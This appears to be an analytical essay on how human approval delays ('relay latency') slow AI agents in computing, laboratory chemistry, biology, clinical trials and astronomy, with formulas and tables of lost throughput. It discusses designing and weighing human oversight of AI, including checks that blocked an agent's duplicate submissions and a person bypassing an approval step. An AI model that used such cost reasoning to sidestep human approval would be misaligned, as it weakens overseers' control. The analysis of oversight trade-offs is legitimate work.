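| The agent chooses and submits each one | 8 | 5.2 hours |
| The agent chooses, with the attentive relay | 8 | 5.4 hours |
| The agent chooses, with the person who comes and goes | 8 | 11.4 hours |
| A person queues every sample at the start | 28 | 18.2 hours |

Even the slower relay therefore takes less time than measuring every sample, if the agent chooses samples as well as it did in the simulation. In the real campaign, the agent never had the chance to skip a sample, because the researcher asked for all 28 to be measured about 20 minutes after approving the original plan.

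### Five days of flow chemistry

*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) argues that in slow, valuable research the physical experiment now takes up more of the schedule than the agent's thinking. A second campaign by Möller and colleagues shows that waiting can take longer than either. Over 5 days and 8 hours, their agent used a flow reactor to improve the yield of a reaction, with results arriving roughly once an hour. The agent worked for 2 hours and 16 minutes, while the equipment ran for 34 hours and was idle for about 94.

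Preparing the hardware caused 45 of those idle hours, and nights made up most of the others. Excluding that preparation, the equipment was idle for about 49 of the remaining 83 hours. The campaign's 26 runs therefore averaged about 1.9 idle hours and 1.3 hours of work each.

Those 1.9 hours are an imperfect measure of relay latency. The agent submitted experiments itself and sometimes worked overnight. A technician had to certify that the right vials were in place before any chemistry began, and even an agent with more authority would have needed someone to load them. A robot that could refill the vials might have saved more time than removing every remaining approval.

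People can also spend a good deal of time thinking about each result. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues compared a language model with a team of chemists who used the same robotic equipment to look for a better catalyst. Möller and colleagues report that the chemists spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning over 160 experiments, or 13 minutes per experiment. The model spent about an hour in total and completed experiments twice as fast.

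But the chemists found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two runs of the model, and human inspection caught reasoning errors that the model had made without warning. A relay doesn't have to choose experiments, so 13 minutes is longer than a simple handover should take, but it is a reasonable guess for someone who thinks through each proposal before approving it. If each experiment takes an hour, the AI would complete 82% as many with this delay as without it, and the person might well make up the loss by rejecting poor proposals.

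### Catalysts and solid materials

Testing many samples together makes a step longer but more useful. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a team that tested 30 catalysts in parallel in two hours. The team built human expertise into the process that learned from the results, and found a record-performing catalyst in five weeks instead of an estimated 60. Even with people in it, the loop could be about twelve times as fast as conventional work. If a person added 46.7 minutes to each two-hour test, the loop would complete 72% as many tests in the same time, and each delay would hold up 30 results instead of one.

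The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes solid materials. Robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays, and each result feeds into the next experiment. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* gives a three-hour bake as an example. Counting only the baking time, an AI would complete 99% as many steps with the attentive relay as it would without a relay, and 79% as many with the person who comes and goes.

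The A-Lab runs experiments without a person approving each one, but it still needs a person when something goes wrong. If a rack jams at night, the robots can't always reset it, so the system alerts a graduate student, who can look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem from bed. If the student slept through an alert at 1 a.m. and woke at 8, the laboratory would lose seven hours, which is more time than two bakes take.

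People also have to check what the laboratory has made. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had produced dozens of new materials within days. They later had to correct the paper after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. People can do this checking after a campaign, so it needn't slow each bake, but an early error could misdirect later experiments.

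According to Scientific American, the A-Lab is installing a furnace that will monitor each reaction as it happens, so that the laboratory can adapt an experiment while it runs. An AI now gets one result from a three-hour bake. With the new furnace, it might adjust the temperature every few minutes, but if a person took 46.7 minutes to relay each change, only three changes could be made during the bake. The relay would therefore limit the AI far more than it does now, even though the bake would take just as long.

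### Machines that don't wait

In all these cases the experiment can pause while a person decides what to do next, unlike a moving machine. No human relay could pass on each steering command to a car, but a test with much shorter delays shows how quickly control breaks down.

*SWIFT* (2026) presents an AI driving system and tests it in a simulator. The researchers delayed each command, while the simulated car continued to follow the previous one. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the system had a driving score of 75.6 and succeeded on 52% of routes. The score fell to 50.2 at 500 milliseconds and to 11.3 at one second, when the system succeeded on fewer than 1% of routes.

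The system also made fewer decisions as the delay grew. At 500 milliseconds it made a fifth as many as at 100, but kept two thirds of its score. At 1,000 milliseconds it lost most of the remaining score. The share of steps kept would not have predicted this pattern, because it gives a late step the same weight as a timely one, even though a car may already have left the road by the time the late step arrives.

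A laboratory instrument that has to hold a laser or a temperature steady poses the same problem. Engineers can use supervisory control here too, with a local controller making the rapid corrections.

### How much of the work survives a relay

The table applies both relay latencies to the slower examples. The durations mostly exclude model time and queues, so the actual cycles are somewhat longer and the actual shares slightly higher. The latencies come from people using coding agents. Someone who has to walk to an instrument or put on gloves may take longer than 84 seconds, even when paying attention.

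| Step | Duration | Source of the duration | Share kept, r = 84 seconds | Share kept, r = 46.7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droplet measurement | 1 minute | Möller and colleagues | 42% | 2% |
| Median agent job on the Harvard cluster | 3.2 minutes | Zheng and colleagues | 70% | 6% |
| Short training run | 5 minutes | Karpathy | 78% | 10% |
| Median agent loop on the Harvard cluster | 16.3 minutes | Zheng and colleagues | 92% | 26% |
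| Ten-minute flow reaction and its measurement | 31 minutes | *Self-Building Labs* | 96% | 40% |
| Separating and weighing one sample | 39 minutes | Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues | 97% | 46% |
| Flow-chemistry experiment | About 1 hour | Möller and colleagues | 98% | 56% |
| Parallel test of 30 catalysts | 2 hours | *The convergent laboratory* | 99% | 72% |
| Training job that the agent stopped | 2 hours 40 minutes | *Athanor* | 99% | 77% |
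| Baking a solid material | 3 hours | Scientific American | 99% | 79% |

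## Steps of days and longer: laboratory biology and clinical trials

A technician or a robot can add a drug to a dish of cells in seconds, but the cells may need a week to grow first. Many steps in biology involve waits like this, and take about as long whether a person or a machine starts them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also notes that automation cannot speed up natural processes.

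A relay that adds an hour would barely slow steps that take days or longer, but the delay is likely to be longer than an hour. An AI's proposal can easily wait for days before anyone starts on it, because laboratory staff have other experiments to run, reagents take days to arrive, and shared instruments have queues.

### How long the biology takes

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues grew *E. coli*, a fast-growing bacterium, for 24 hours to produce a fluorescent protein. They also made the protein without living cells, by mixing DNA with the contents of broken-open bacteria, and this usually took 20 hours.

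In cloning, researchers join pieces of DNA and put the result into bacteria, which copy it. One cycle takes one to two days, according to OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025). The standard joining reaction takes only 30 minutes, so researchers presumably spend most of the cycle waiting for the bacteria to grow into visible colonies.

Human cells are slower. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested drugs on cells from the human retina. The cells had to multiply until they covered the bottom of each well, then mature for seven more days. The test itself took about four hours, one with the drug and three with tiny beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them.

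Experiments on whole animals can take years. Laboratory mice commonly live for two to three years, so a study of whether a drug extends their lives takes about that long. The large phase 3 clinical trials that usually come before a drug's approval typically last one to four years. A trial that measures whether a cancer returns within two years of treatment has to follow patients for two years.

A long preparation doesn't always have to delay the next result, though. In the retinal test, the week of growth comes before the drug and is the same whichever drug the researchers choose, so a laboratory that always had plates of mature cells ready could test a new proposal in about four hours. The relay would then matter more, because a one-day relay would make a seven-day experiment 1.14 times as long but a four-hour one seven times as long.

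### Drug candidates from Co-Scientist and Robin

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Google's researchers used it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. According to *Eye on AI*, an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, a panel of 30 experts assessed the proposals. The researchers then tested five of the drugs in the laboratory, and three were active against the leukaemia.

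AACR gives no times for the panel or the experiments. Thirty specialists could easily take longer to reply than leukaemia cells take to respond to a drug, so the assessment may have been the slowest part. It may also have saved time, if the experts rejected drugs that wouldn't have worked.

A good proposal can make up for a slow relay. Google DeepMind describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University searched for drugs against liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz chose two drugs, and the AI system Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. With so few drugs this could be luck, but if better proposals saved Peltz one week-long round of failed tests, they would offset a week of waiting.

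Co-Scientist can also take much longer to think than a coding agent. The microbiologist José Penadés asked it how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance, a question his team had spent most of a decade on. It replied within two days, and its first choice matched the team's unpublished answer. With two days of model time and a three-day experiment, the cycle lasts five days. A one-day relay then makes it 1.2 times as long, compared with 1.33 times if the model had answered at once.

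FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin to cover more of the cycle. Robin reads the literature, chooses a laboratory test, proposes drugs and analyses the results, while people do the physical work. Ghareeb and colleagues used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed making retinal cells better at clearing debris, and the researchers tested five of its candidate drugs. After analysing the results, Robin proposed more drugs and an experiment to see how one of the first five affected gene activity in the cells. The researchers tested ten drugs in the second round, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

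According to AACR, the researchers estimated that Robin cut the time needed to prepare for an experiment from more than 300 hours to less than two. Two hours is about 1% of the week the cells need to mature, so model time was negligible here.

The relay latency is harder to work out. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the project took two and a half months from the first idea for Robin to the submission of the paper. Growing the cells for the two rounds took at least two weeks of that, if the researchers grew them one after the other. The rest includes building the software, writing the paper and any waiting. Ghareeb and colleagues give the incubation times in their methods section, but not how long each proposal waited before someone began work on it.

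Three hundred hours is seven and a half working weeks. If that estimate is right, Robin saved its users more time than most relays would add, even though it only recommended experiments. But the estimate comes from Robin's own developers, and a team that already knew the field might have needed much less preparation.

The researchers also did more than carry out instructions. Robin suggested feeding the cells fragments of the retina's light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads because those were available. Robin's outlines weren't precise enough to follow at the bench, so someone had to fill in the details. People also repeated its analysis. For ripasudil, Robin's analysis agent found a 7.5-fold increase in the cells' ability to clear debris, whereas the human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. A day spent on such a check adds about 14% to a seven-day experiment, which seems worthwhile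 when an exaggerated result could misdirect the next round.

### GPT-5 with people and with robots

OpenAI has tried its model GPT-5 in both arrangements, though on different problems. In the first project, with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, the model tried to make cloning more efficient. It proposed eight to ten reactions per round, and scientists carried them out and uploaded the results. Their only other input was clarifying questions, so they were about as close to a pure relay as laboratory work allows.

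The model went through five rounds and 44 reactions, plus one round on ways of getting the DNA into bacteria. The final method produced 79 times as many correct clones as the original. At one to two days each, five rounds would take five to ten days, but OpenAI doesn't report how long they took. If each round had waited a day for a scientist to start it, the five rounds would have taken 1.5 to 2 times as long.

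In the second project, GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make protein as cheaply as possible without using living cells. The model designed plates that each held 78 different mixtures. Robots dispensed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured the protein, while staff prepared and loaded the materials. After six rounds, the best mixture cost 40% less per gram of protein than the previous record.

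| | Cloning, carried out by people | Protein synthesis, carried out by robots |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 5 | 6 |
| Reactions or mixtures tested | 44 | 29,527 |
| Average per round | About 9 | About 4,900 |
| Time the biology needs | 1 to 2 days | Usually 20 hours |
| Total time | Not reported | 6 months |

(Smith and colleagues also give a larger total of 36,000 mixtures, which presumably includes tests outside the six rounds.)

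Rounds of experiments averaged a month each in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), although the reaction took less than a day. The paper describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of the life sciences, and autonomous laboratories as the way to remove it. Iteration stayed slow in this project, but the robots made each round much bigger by running many plates at once. Running 480 plates one after another, at 20 hours each, would have taken 400 days.

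Smith and colleagues don't say how the six months divide up, but their staff did more than load the machines. During the first round they remade several stock solutions because identical mixtures were giving different results. They later bought ingredients that the model had specified, and after the third round they changed the DNA and improved the bacterial extract. The last three rounds took two months, compared with about four for the first three.

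If Ginkgo had required a scientist to approve every round before the robots started, and each approval had taken a day, the project would have taken six days longer, or about 3%. Doing without the robots would have added far more time, since a person who could prepare 100 mixtures a day would need 49 working days for an average round. A robotic laboratory saves this labour whether or not the AI needs permission to use it, so it would keep nearly all of its advantage if the human relay only approved experiments.

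The approver would have had little to catch. Software checked every design before it ran and rejected those that broke the laboratory's rules. Only two of the 480 plates turned out to have fundamental flaws. In one, a mistake in converting units left only two sugars in the wells. At ten minutes per plate, a person would have spent 80 hours checking designs to save two plates at most.

### Waits that a robot also faces

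A laboratory delay counts as relay latency only if letting the AI send instructions straight to a machine would remove it. A project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison shows how long the other delays can be. Over 20 rounds, an algorithm designed enzymes to withstand heat, and a robot made and tested them. According to the Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center's *‘Self-driving lab’ speeds protein discovery process*, a round takes a person three to four days and a robot about nine hours. At that rate, the robot should have finished in about seven and a half days, but the 20 rounds took almost six months. The ten-year-old robot kept breaking down, new parts took two and a half months to arrive, and the team eventually moved the work to another laboratory's robots.

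In theory, a robot is eight to eleven times as fast as a person at this work. In practice it was at most about twice as fast, based on an estimate by Jacob Rapp, who led the study, that a person would need up to a year. The team thinks that with better planning, a robot could finish 20 rounds in about two months. Each round would then take three days, still eight times as long as the robot's nine hours of work per round.

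The table sorts the common delays.

| Delay | Would a robot face it? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Cells grow or a reaction runs | Yes | Step duration |
| A supplier delivers a reagent | Yes | Step duration |
| Other users are ahead in the queue for an instrument | Yes | Step duration |
| Nobody has read the proposal yet | No | Relay latency |
| A researcher puts off ordering the reagent | No | Relay latency |
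| Staff are at home for the night or the weekend | Only if staff must load the machine | Usually relay latency |
| The robot breaks down | Yes, but a person working by hand would not | The autonomous system's own delay |

Delays that occur with or without a relay, like the queue on a computing cluster, make the relay's proportional slowdown smaller. Suppose a three-day assay (a test that measures some biological effect) needs a reagent that takes five days to arrive. An AI that could order the reagent directly would have its result in eight days. If a person takes a day to approve the proposal, the result takes nine days, or 1.13 times as long. If the reagent were already in the lab, the same one-day delay would make the assay take 1.33 times as long. If the reagent has to be ordered and the person also waits two days before placing the order, the result takes 11 days, or 1.38 times as long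 as if the AI had ordered it directly.

Laboratories can often work around a missing reagent. The cloning project left reactions that needed unusual reagents for a later round. Ginkgo's staff added the ingredients that GPT-5 had requested in the third and fourth rounds, and the model meanwhile used what was in stock. The researchers who worked with Robin chose the beads themselves. An AI with an accurate list of the laboratory's supplies could avoid some of these delays without help.

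Queues are harder to avoid. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. The extra time can change the result as well as delay it, because the reaction may continue. From the fourth round, Smith and colleagues gave GPT-5 the actual incubation times. Google DeepMind notes that many scientists already struggle to get time in shared facilities, and expects AI-generated ideas to make the shortage worse.

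### A three-day assay with a slower relay

The relay alone can still add a delay of an hour to a week. An hour is realistic if a technician is already at the bench, and a day if the technician sees the proposal the next morning. The table gives the slowdown for each delay, ignoring model time.

| Step | Duration | Relay latency of 1 hour | 1 day | 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round of enzyme tests by a robot | 9 hours | 1.11 | 3.67 | 19.7 |
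| Protein synthesis without cells | 20 hours | 1.05 | 2.20 | 9.40 |
| Longer cloning cycle | 2 days | 1.02 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| Three-day assay | 3 days | 1.01 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Maturing retinal cells | 7 days | 1.01 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Following a patient for a year | 365 days | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Relaying a three-day assay through a person loses almost no time if the person responds within an hour or so. With a one-day delay, the AI completes 75% as many assays as it would alone, and with a one-week delay, only 30%. Web searches with a 36-second cycle also fall to 30% when the attentive person relays them, adding 84 seconds to each.

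Ordinary planning can cause delays fairly close to a week. Suppose the staff decide every Monday morning which experiments to run that week. A three-day assay that starts on Monday finishes on Thursday, and the next one starts the following Monday. The relay latency is four days and the series takes 2.33 times as long, even though everyone replies promptly. Cutting the wait to one day would reduce the slowdown to 1.33 and could be done without a robot, just by changing the timetable.

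Even a person who responds promptly may be too slow for the shortest biological steps. The Wisconsin enzymes could be produced without living cells, which is one reason a robot could finish a round in nine hours. If a person had to approve each round and took a day to do so, a reliable robot would be idle almost three quarters of the time. Faster methods in biology will probably increase the share of time lost to relays, just as faster models do in computing.

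### When only a person can do the work

The comparison so far has assumed a machine that could have done the step, but for much of biology no such machine exists. Google DeepMind points out that automated laboratories suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are still at an early stage. Where no robot can do the work, the formula compares the person with an imaginary one. Removing the person would prevent the experiment rather than speed it up.

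A laboratory can still measure how long its approvals take. If a senior scientist takes a day to approve an AI's proposal and the technician is then busy for two more, only the first day is relay latency, because an AI authorized to assign work directly to the technician would also have to wait the other two.

Robots are beginning to take over some of the manual work. Red Queen Bio and the company Robot on Rails built one that carries out cloning protocols written in plain English. In a trial of one of GPT-5's methods, the improvement over the standard method was 2.13-fold when the robot did the work and 2.39-fold when people did. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as people did. That may be enough for comparing two methods, though not for a project that needs the clones.

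The need for human hands also limits the harm an AI can do. Le Cong of Stanford University told GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, that AI is "still incapable" in areas with a physical execution step, though it is making progress. Cong was discussing the risk that an AI might produce a virus, which it couldn't do without a human accomplice. While this is true, a person who refuses dangerous requests provides some protection and adds almost no delay, since somebody has to do the work anyway. If a laboratory bought a robot that could do the work, keeping that person would add a real delay, and the laboratory would have to decide whether to accept it.

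Clinical trials are even further from automation. Robin's drug candidates have shown their effects only in cells, and Nature Asia reports that they would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Even an AI with no relay would have to wait for regulators to give permission and for doctors to recruit patients, treat them and see how they do.

A month's delay before a manager acts on the AI's recommendation makes a one-year trial only about 8% longer. A drug usually goes through only three phases of trials before approval, so a one-week delay in each would add three weeks to a process that takes years.

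## What counts as one step

A week of cell growth or a year of patient follow-up is one long step only if nobody has to decide anything in the meantime. Many long experiments include decisions that must be made quickly, such as when to stop a pump or photograph an event that lasts a minute. Conversely, twenty short steps count as one longer step if people approve them all at once. The step duration in the relay formula therefore depends partly on how people organise the work.

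### Twenty minutes to save the data

The Neil Gehrels Swift Observatory is a NASA satellite that looks for gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from events such as colliding neutron stars. Staff upload its ordinary observing plan each weekday, and each plan lasts one or two days (Kennea, 2026, *The Constant Evolution of the Neil Gehrels Swift Observatory*). If someone takes an hour to approve the next plan, the satellite loses no observing time as long as the new plan arrives before the old one runs out.

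People have much less time to act with one of Swift's instruments. It records every photon that strikes its detector, which is too much data to send to Earth, so it overwrites the record after roughly 20 to 30 minutes. If another observatory reports a burst that Swift's own software missed, someone has to send a command to save the record before then.

At first, people arranged these commands by hand. Tohuvavohu, Kennea and colleagues (2020) report in *Gamma-ray Urgent Archiver for Novel Opportunities (GUANO)* that requesting a contact through a relay satellite took them at least 25 minutes, and that nobody was there to do it outside working hours. In 2019, about 70% of attempts succeeded when the alert came during working hours, and almost none did at other times. After the team automated the whole sequence in early 2020, the success rate rose to about 90%. Staff were present for 45 of the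 week's 168 hours, so if alerts arrived evenly through the week, the manual system would have saved only about 19% of the records.

The slowdown formula doesn't fit this kind of loss, because the satellite doesn't wait for an answer. What matters is how often the person misses the deadline:

expected loss per decision = (chance that r exceeds the time available) × (cost of missing it)

A reply that misses the deadline by a week is no worse than one that misses it by a minute, so the mean wait is no longer the right figure. Someone who replied like the developers in the coding logs would meet about 90% of 20-minute deadlines, despite a mean wait of 46.7 minutes. They would miss at least a fifth of three-minute deadlines, since 20 to 30% of waits in the larger collection lasted more than five minutes. Both figures are optimistic for astronomy, because the developers had usually been at work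 when the wait began, whereas a burst can happen at 3 a.m.

Pointing a telescope at a burst can be even more urgent, because the visible light fades within minutes. Robotic telescopes on the ground can start observing 10 to 60 seconds after the alert, according to *Early Optical Follow-up of Gamma-Ray Bursts* (2026), so a person who added 84 seconds would more than double the delay. Swift can begin turning about ten seconds after a request arrives, but its median response is about 37 minutes because the Earth, Moon or Sun usually blocks the view. A person who approves the request while the target is out of sight adds no delay.

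Another approach is to limit how long the system waits. The pipeline in *A robotic pipeline for fast GRB followup with the Las Cumbres observatory* (2019) gives a person one minute to intervene, then submits the observation. For a burst in July 2018, the telescope started observing after 710 seconds, so the one-minute wait made up about 8% of the delay. The limit keeps relay latency to a minute at most, but it also means the system treats no response as approval.

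### A pump that stops too late

Bacteria given too much glucose make by-products that interfere with their growth. Many laboratories therefore add glucose only when the bacteria run out, which causes a sharp rise in dissolved oxygen. A pump starts when the oxygen rises above an upper threshold and stops when it falls below a lower one.

In one batch described in *Development and application of an ANN-perception-based autonomous control system for Escherichia coli* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the oxygen reading fell too slowly between 14 and 16 hours into the run, and the pump delivered 1.6 grams of glucose in one pulse, which would have taken about six minutes at the set rate. The bacteria then leaked the protein they were supposed to accumulate, and its signal in the surrounding liquid was 80 to 99% higher than in three other batches. If the pump had kept running until a person switched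 it off 46.7 minutes later, it would have added roughly another 11 grams.

Zhou and colleagues built an automatic controller that reads the oxygen level every second and stops any pulse after three minutes. Decisions between batches come much less often. The starter cultures alone took 28 hours to grow, and some batches then ran for more than 20 hours. A person who took an hour to approve the next batch would lengthen that cycle by only about 2%, but a delay of minutes in relaying a command to stop the pump could ruin a batch.

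Some processes recover from a late decision. In *The impact of technical failures during cultivation of an inclusion body process*, Pekarsky, Konopek and Spadiut (2019) created four faults in bacterial cultures by switching off the temperature control, switching off the acidity control, stopping the feed, and overfeeding the cells. Each fault lasted 1 to 1.4 hours, about as long as they expected staff to take to notice and repair it. None of the faults reduced the product yield. The culture that overheated from 30 to 40 °C even produced protein that was easier to refold into its proper shape.

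They tried each fault only once and didn't test whether the protein still worked. The protein also forms solid clumps inside the cell, which probably protect it. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every short decision as urgent. Even in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the best automatic batch produced only about 6% more protein than the best manually controlled one.

### Approving twenty steps at once

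A person can also handle several steps together. If one reply covers k steps that run one after another, the steps take kc and the person adds r only once:

slowdown = (kc + r)/(kc) = 1 + r/(kc)

For the search loop with a 10-second cycle and an 84-second relay, approving 20 searches at once makes them take 1 + 84/200 = 1.42 times as long as they would without the relay, compared with 9.4 times as long when approving them one at a time.

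| Searches per approval | Slowdown, r = 84 seconds | Slowdown, r = 46.7 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 | 281 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 57 |
| 20 | 1.42 | 15 |
| 100 | 1.08 | 3.8 |

These figures assume the person only approves the list. If the person also spends h seconds carrying out each step, the slowdown can't fall below 1 + h/c, which is 5.5 if typing and pasting each search takes 45 seconds. A careful approver would also need longer to read twenty queries than one.

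Swift's operators use bundles like this to search large areas of sky. They can upload a file of 100 to 200 commands with start and stop times. For safety, the file may contain only commands to observe a target or abort an observation. After detectors picked up gravitational waves from a neutron-star merger in 2017, Swift observed 744 separate fields. If each field needs one command, covering them all would take four to eight uploads. A fixed list suits this work because the next field to search seldom depends on what Swift found in the last one.

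### What a fixed list gives up

Most investigations, like the earlier one into a supplier's prices, are less predictable. If someone has to approve all the searches in advance, the list will include some useless ones and leave out others that the AI turns out to need.

Suppose a fixed list needs q times as many steps as a search that responds to each result. The slowdown becomes

q × (1 + r/(kc))

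With the attentive relay and bundles of 20 searches, the fixed list is faster than approving searches one at a time as long as q is below 9.4/1.42, or about 6.6, so it can save time even when most of its searches are wasted. For 72-hour experiments run one after another with the 46.7-minute relay, q would have to be below about 1.01. One wasted experiment in a hundred would cancel the gain, so there is little reason to bundle them.

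The best evidence on q comes from Bayesian optimisation, in which a program builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. If the program chooses a batch of experiments at once, it can't use the results of some to choose the others. In *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* (2025), the program needed the fewest experiments when it chose them one at a time, and it generally made slower progress per experiment with larger batches.

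But the penalty can be close to zero. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (2019) reports an almost proportional speed-up with batches of up to 64 on a robot-pushing problem, so q stayed near 1. In *AutoDiscovery* (2025), an AI analysing medical data took about eight hours to run either 100 analyses one at a time or 500 in batches of five, and running more at once didn't reduce the number of surprising findings. In *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025), batches of up to 128 generally improved the results on one task, and only larger batches made them worse.

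The penalty probably depends on how much each choice relies on the previous result. Azimi, Jalali and Fern (2011), in *Dynamic Batch Bayesian Optimization*, noticed that experiments chosen one at a time are sometimes almost independent of each other. Their program bundles only those experiments, and it ran substantially faster on eight test problems with little loss of quality. A person could likewise approve an AI's unrelated searches together and leave the rest until the answers come back.

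The dye experiment from the Toronto laboratory shows how a slow relay can make a fixed list faster than an agent that chooses each sample. In the simulation by Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, the agent typically measured the best of the 28 samples at about its seventh injection, while a random order would take 14.5 injections on average. The simulation assumed 15 minutes per injection, much less than the 39 minutes between samples in the real campaign. At that speed, eight injections with a 46.7-minute approval before each would take 8.2 hours, while measuring all 28 samples after a single approval would take 7.8 hours.

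### Handing over the rule

The person can also avoid wasted steps by approving a rule for responding to results instead of a list of twenty searches. The rule might be to identify the supplier's owner, follow up anything unusual in the owner's accounts, and stop after twenty searches. The slowdown is still 1.42, and later searches can depend on earlier ones. But the AI chooses those searches itself, so it is autonomous for the length of the bundle, which is again supervisory control.

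In the dye experiment, the researcher approved the objective, the method and other limits, but not the order of the injections. There are more than 10²⁴ ways to choose and order 20 injections from 28 samples, so nobody could have reviewed them all. The software that checked the agent's requests blocked or deferred 12 of them, including three attempts to submit a sample that was already in the queue. These checks can keep an agent within its limits, but they can't detect whether an experiment is chemically hazardous.

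With a tight limit on injections, the agent started with the samples it expected to be informative. When it was allowed 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the samples in order and didn't reach the best one until the 21st. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues tried the larger limit only once, so this may not be typical, but it suggests that a generous bundle can make an agent less selective.

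People may also need to change a rule after handing it over. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so when the researcher raised the real campaign's limit from 20 injections to 30, the change went directly into the database, bypassing the approval process meant to control it.

Programmers have begun to write such rules for coding agents. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, calls them loop specifications. Each contains a trigger, a goal, a way to check the result, a rule for stopping, and a memory of earlier attempts. Of 50 published examples Macedo examined, 35 used automatic tests or fixed rules to check the work, and only one relied mainly on a person.

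### Experiments side by side

One relay can also cover many experiments that run at the same time. If a person took a day to approve one of the 78-mixture plates in the protein project by Smith and colleagues, the delay would average about 18 minutes per mixture. The first round had 7,502 mixtures, so a one-day delay to approve the whole round would average less than 12 seconds per mixture.

The one-day relay makes each round of 20-hour reactions 2.2 times as long, whether the round tests one mixture or thousands. The relayed laboratory could test as many mixtures in the same time by putting 2.2 times as many in each round, but it would have fewer chances to learn from the results. In the protein project, the lowest cost fell with each successive round, although some of the improvement came from better ingredients.

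*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes how a program that runs experiments in synchronous batches waits for the slowest one to finish before it chooses the next batch. A laboratory could instead start a new experiment whenever a machine becomes free. With 24 machines and 24-hour experiments, it would make a decision about once an hour.

With a one-hour relay, each machine would run for 24 hours and wait for one, so its cycle would be only 4% longer and the output would not halve. The relevant step length is the time between decisions for one machine, or more generally for one line of work. However, somebody would have to answer at all hours, which a single daily batch avoids.

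### The decision interval

The relay formula uses the decision interval as its step. This is the time between one decision that depends on new information and the next such decision in the same line of work. A step ends only with a result that can change what happens next. Macedo uses a similar test for coding agents, where a loop is worthwhile only if the result of one turn changes the next action. Otherwise, a fixed schedule is enough.

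If the work stops until the person answers, the decision interval replaces c in the slowdown formula. If the work continues, the relevant comparison is between the relay latency and the time available to react.

A literature review can have a long or a short decision interval, depending on how the queries are chosen. If the reviewers fix 80 queries in advance and the AI needs 15 seconds for each, the interval is 20 minutes, and an 84-second approval makes the searching take 1.07 times as long. If the AI follows references from one paper to the next, the interval is 15 seconds, and the same relay makes the searching take 6.6 times as long. Many reviews probably fall in between. With ten rounds of eight queries, for example, the interval is two minutes and the searching takes 1.7 times as long.

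In a cell-culture experiment, the interval depends on what the researchers want to observe. It is a week if they leave the cells to mature for that long before measuring them. If they want to film cells dividing, they have minutes to react. In a 16-hour run without an operator, the microscope software *AutoScanJ* detected 14 cell divisions as they began and filmed each for an hour. If the software had waited 46.7 minutes for a person to approve each film, it would have captured only the last 13 minutes of that hour.

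Other cell experiments leave no time for a person to step in. The microscope in Alvelid, Damenti and colleagues (2022), *Event-triggered STED imaging*, switches to a detailed view within 40 milliseconds of a change in a living cell, though people can choose in advance which events trigger the switch. *Model predictive control guided with optimal experimental design for pulse-based parallel cultivation* (2021) divides decisions in a similar way for eight simulated bacterial cultures. One program occasionally revises the plan for the whole experiment, while a separate controller for each culture makes adjustments at every time step. A person could approve the revised plans without approving each adjustment.

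For a training run, the length of one step depends on whether the run pauses for a person to read its results. Suppose a six-week run produces a test result every hour, and a person takes 46.7 minutes to read each one. If training stops until the person approves each result, the run takes 10.7 weeks. If training continues while the person reads, the reading adds no delay. When a result reveals a fault, the run wastes another 46.7 minutes of computing before the person stops it, which is less than 0.1% of the six weeks.

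## From lost time to lost value

An AI that completes a tenth as many steps may still deliver most of its value, or none of it. The fourth premise of the claim about relays was that lost value follows lost time. Whether this is true depends partly on whether the AI has a fixed amount of time or a fixed amount of work.

### A set time or a set amount of work

In a fixed period, a relay reduces the number of steps by the fraction r/(c + r). If every step is worth the same, it reduces the value by the same fraction, so the loss depends on the ratio of r to c. With the attentive person, the search loop loses 89% of its value and the 72-hour experiments lose 0.03%.

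Now suppose the AI needs a fixed number of steps, n, to finish. The relay delays the result by nr, however long each step takes. With the attentive person, eighty steps finish 1.9 hours late, whether each step is a search or a three-day experiment.

Economists usually put a price on waiting by discounting future gains at a constant rate, as *Why wait?* (2026) describes. If the value of a result decays at a constant rate δ, a result that arrives after time t keeps the fraction exp(−δt) of its value. The autonomous system finishes at time nc and the relayed one at n(c + r), so compared with the autonomous system, the relayed one loses

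fraction of value lost = 1 − exp(−δnr)

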